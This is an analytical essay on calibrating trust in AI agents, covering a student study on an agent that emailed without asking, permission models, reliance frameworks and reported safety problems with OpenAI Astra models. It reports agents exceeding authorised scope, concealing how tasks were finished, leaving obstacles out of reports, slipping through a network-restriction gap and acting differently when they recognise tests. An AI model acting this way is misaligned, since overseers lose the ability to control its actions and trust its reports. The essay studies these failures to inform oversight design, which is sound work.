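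Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule, and they wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any of the other four tasks. In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that it had saved the schedule as a file. Their answers did not differ significantly between tasks on how much supervision the agent needed, how well they understood what it would do, or how much they wanted to check the result.

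Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students calibrated their trust per task instead of per agent. But students may have had one general level of trust in the agent and made an exception for sending email, since average trust in the other four tasks ranged only from 3.80 to 3.95. Individual students' trust may have varied more across tasks than the averages do, because students agreed only weakly on how to rank the tasks.

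The wish to be asked first was about 2.1 points higher for the email than the average for the other tasks, while trust was only about 0.8 lower. A larger loss from a mistake could explain the difference. Suppose each interruption is a loss of 0.05 to a user, and asking first always prevents the loss from a mistake. If she trusts the agent at 0.95 to search her files and a bad search means a loss of 0.5, asking first prevents an average loss of 0.025, which is less than the loss from the interruption. If she trusts it at 0.90 to send an email and a bad email means a loss of 10, asking first prevents an average loss of 1. Her trust is almost the same in both cases, so wanting to approve an action doesn't necessarily mean she has little trust in the agent to do it.

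The study cannot establish why students reacted differently to the email. The assignment check had higher stakes but hardly worried them, so Pochampally and colleagues suggest that they reacted to the email because it was irreversible and visible to someone else. But in the assignment check the agent only read files and gave advice, and the student would still have had to submit the work. The comparison may show only that people want more control over an agent that acts than over one that advises. The researchers accept that the two tasks differ in several ways and that a further study should vary reversibility and visibility separately. Every student also did the email task second, so the order may have affected their reactions. Students knew that no professor would receive the email, so little was at stake for them.

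### When good work is not enough

The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her approval. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the quality of the work concerns the agent's ability, and respect for what the user authorised concerns its integrity. One student wrote that the agent had done a good job with the information it had, but that letting it send the email unchecked might be risky.

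The two can clearly differ in principle, but the study does not separate them completely. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its poorer quality may explain some of the lost trust.

Whether the agent exceeded its authority is also debatable. The students' written scenario asked for the email to be sent, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The agent obeyed the order and failed to guess an unstated limit. In terms of contractual trust, the student was relying on an unspoken part of the contract. A designer can fix this by adding a preview, but a preview may not prevent a different failure, in which the agent ignores a limit the user has stated.

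### Trusted, permitted and done

An agent's user has to keep track of three easily confused sets of actions: those she judges safe to leave to the agent (her trusted action set), those the system allows (the permission list), and those the agent actually takes, which may differ from both. In the student study, the researchers had given the agent an email account, so sending email was on the permission list. But it seems not to have been in most students' trusted action sets, at least without a preview.

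The leader's reporting agent shows some of the possible combinations:

| Action | Trusted | Permitted | Done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the crew's statements | yes | yes | yes | useful work |
| Look up a street name online | yes | no | no | help she loses |
| Email the report without showing her | no | yes | yes | delegation regret |
| Delete the original statements | no | yes | no | a risk she may not notice |
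| Open hospital records with a colleague's password | no | no | yes | a breach |

The fourth row is the easiest to miss because an agent that has never deleted the originals has a record that looks perfect, even if nothing would stop it from deleting them tomorrow. The last row is possible because the software that enforces a permission list can fail.

Each kind of mismatch has its own remedy. If the leader undertrusts the agent, she needs evidence of what it does well. If the permission list is wrong, someone has to change the settings. If the agent bypasses the settings, its developer has to change how it behaves or make them harder to bypass. A survey that asks only whether she trusts the agent would not show which remedy applies.

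Pochampally and colleagues propose that users set permissions by type of action. For example, an agent might ask every time before sending an email, never before searching, and once before writing files. Fifteen of their 20 students wanted better previews, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers warn that too many settings could lead people to allow everything or nothing.

### A model that finished more and obeyed less

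In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, internal tests showed that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

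The gain and the loss may be connected. An agent has most reason to exceed its limits when it is stuck, so training it not to give up could make it both finish more tasks and overstep more often. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Suppose two versions of an agent each attempt 100 tasks, with these invented results:

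| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within its limits | 80 | 75 |
| Finished by exceeding its limits | 5 | 20 |
| Not finished | 15 | 5 |

If the leader counts finished tasks, her trust should rise from 0.85 to 0.95. If she counts only tasks finished within the limits, it should fall from 0.80 to 0.75. Neither figure shows that the agent now oversteps the limits four times as often, so a model with a single probability of success is not enough. She needs to record overstepping separately and give it its own loss.

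Honest reporting matters for the same reason. If the new version hides how it finished those 20 tasks, she sees 95 clean successes and her trust rises when it should fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users. A trust model should also separate obedience from honesty, because an agent that breaks a restriction and admits it at least gives its user accurate evidence.

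### What two recent proposals would write down

Pranav V and colleagues start from computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 point that someone who runs a program also relies on the compiler that produced it, which she usually cannot inspect. Agents that write software now pass work to one another in a similar chain. One agent may draft the design and another write the code, so a developer who approved the design once still relies on it through the code. A model with one trustor and one trustee does not represent this chain.

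Their framework describes each case of reliance in three parts:

- Who is relying on the agent: a developer, another agent, or an organisation.
- How they rely on it. Reliance is "assistive" if a person stays in charge and checks the output, and "delegated" if the agent acts on its own. It is "process" reliance during repeated rounds of revision, and "propagated" if others will later build on the result.
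- Which properties need evidence: whether the output works, fits the project, can be checked and stays consistent between runs, and how serious a failure would be.

The evidence needed to trust the same code can vary with the situation. If a developer reads a fix before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and suits the surrounding code. If an agent installs the fix without review, the consequences of failure matter most, because people may not notice a subtle error until the software breaks.

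The framework mostly specifies a product, such as a design or a fix, while other models specify an action. This helps with open-ended action sets because the developer can judge the product without listing every step that might lead to it. But the developer can't tell from a correct fix whether the agent deleted something along the way. The worked example addresses this in one case by requiring a log of the actions the agent took without review.

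The four forms of reliance also cover two separate questions, who is in charge and whether the result will last, but the worked example gives each case only one label. Changes that agents make to a company's software without review are both "delegated" and "propagated", but the table lists them only as "delegated". Giving each case a label for each question would solve this. Pranav V and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and leave testing it to later work.

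Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) focuses more on what an agent reports afterwards. Lumbroso calls language "cybernetic" when it serves to get a person to act or approve, and "epistemic" when it helps her understand what happened in a way she can check. Suppose an agent reports that it found two conflicting versions of some code and kept the newer one. This could be an honest account or just a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds that the older version still used a component that someone had removed, the developer can check the reason. She can also see that the choice might have been different if the component were still there.

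Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, and describes a test of whether these conditions are genuine. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts whether a particular change, such as restoring the component, would reverse the choice. The same model then works from the original instructions twice, once with the change and once without. If the reader predicts a reversal but the model makes the same choice both times, the stated reason may not have influenced its decision. A mismatch can also mean that the record is incomplete or the model is inconsistent, so it should be investigated.

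Nobody has yet run this test on the cases in the paper, but an early sign from practice is discouraging. Lumbroso's project audited ten of the conditions that people and agents had written in real use, and all ten described how hard it would be to reverse the choice instead of what would trigger a reversal.

The proposal suits agents well in one respect, because the agent records each choice as it makes it, so nobody needs to list the choices in advance. But, as Lumbroso acknowledges, the agent can leave out a consequential choice, so the user also needs an independent log. The agent also can't undo sending an email by recording a good reason afterward.

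### Trust as an acceptance rate

Researchers who study software developers could test both proposals, but they would first have to define trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* found that 58 of the 2,670 papers published by leading software-engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Only three of the 58 defined it, and only one used an established model, that of Lee and See. Some of the 58 are about other subjects, such as trust between contributors to open-source projects, so these counts describe software-engineering research as a whole, not just research on coding assistants.

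Some studies of coding assistants measure trust by how often developers accept suggested code. That rate measures reliance, and developers may accept code for reasons that have little to do with the assistant, such as being short of time or expecting automated tests to catch errors. The review calls relying on tests in this way "trust laundering", because trust in the tests replaces trust in the assistant. The developer may also have little to lose, since reviewers, security teams and users deal with much of the harm from a fault, sometimes after the developer has left the company.

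An acceptance rate is even less informative when an agent acts by itself, because there may be no suggestion to accept. The students never approved the final text of the email. A study of agents would have to ask people directly about their trust, and separately record what they permitted and what the agent did.

### Narrow the actions or judge the agent?

One response to open-ended agents is to restrict them until the existing models apply. If the leader's agent may only read one folder and write drafts, she can assign a trust value and a threshold to each action, and an engineer can verify rules about the listed actions. But the agent can then do much less for her. Asking her to approve everything else is not a good substitute, because forty requests at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes, and she would probably start approving them unread. Lumbroso notes that several coding agents already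 ask people to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available.

She could instead restrict the effects of the agent's actions, which does not require listing them. If the agent works on copies of the files and cannot send anything out of the computer, she can lose at most the time it wastes. If that loss is 0.1 and a finished report is worth 1, her threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, for every action under these restrictions, including those she has not thought of.

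Similarly, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This approach works only if the barrier holds. OpenAI had paused the training after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, according to Digital Trends. The approach also can't cover the whole job, because the report eventually has to go to the hospital.

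The other response is to model the agent's dispositions, such as whether it stops at a limit, asks when it is unsure and reports honestly. This returns to general trust. As in Faulkner's account of trusting a person, the leader would expect the agent to do the right thing without specifying what that is. One estimate could then cover actions nobody listed. Developers can also try to change a disposition directly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward correct behaviour.

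But dispositions are hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that preceded the shelved one, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, and even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an agent that oversteps 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without doing so.

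A more serious difficulty is that the disposition itself may depend on context. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside an explicit list of what was in scope in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. The score of zero therefore did not measure a trait that holds in every context. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra also suggest that evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

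OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's own assessment, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, being tested is another context, and trust based on test results may not carry over to real work.

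Restricting an agent's effects seems the safer place to start, because it relies least on evidence about the agent's dispositions. But any agent with enough freedom to be useful can still do things its user has not listed, so the user also needs some estimate of its dispositions. Trusting an agent within a domain, as *Trust within Limits* proposes for people, is a reasonable compromise.

The leader could begin by reading every report before it goes out. Suppose she has read 50, and in all of them the agent stayed within its limits and made no serious mistake. Starting from an even prior, her trust is 51/52, or about 0.98. If the harm from a bad report to the hospital would be 20 times the value of the time she saves by not reading it, her threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95, and she can let the agent send routine reports by itself. If the harm from a bad statement to the press would be 100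 times that value, the threshold is about 0.99, and she should still read those statements first. After an update to the agent, she should go back to reading some of the hospital reports too.
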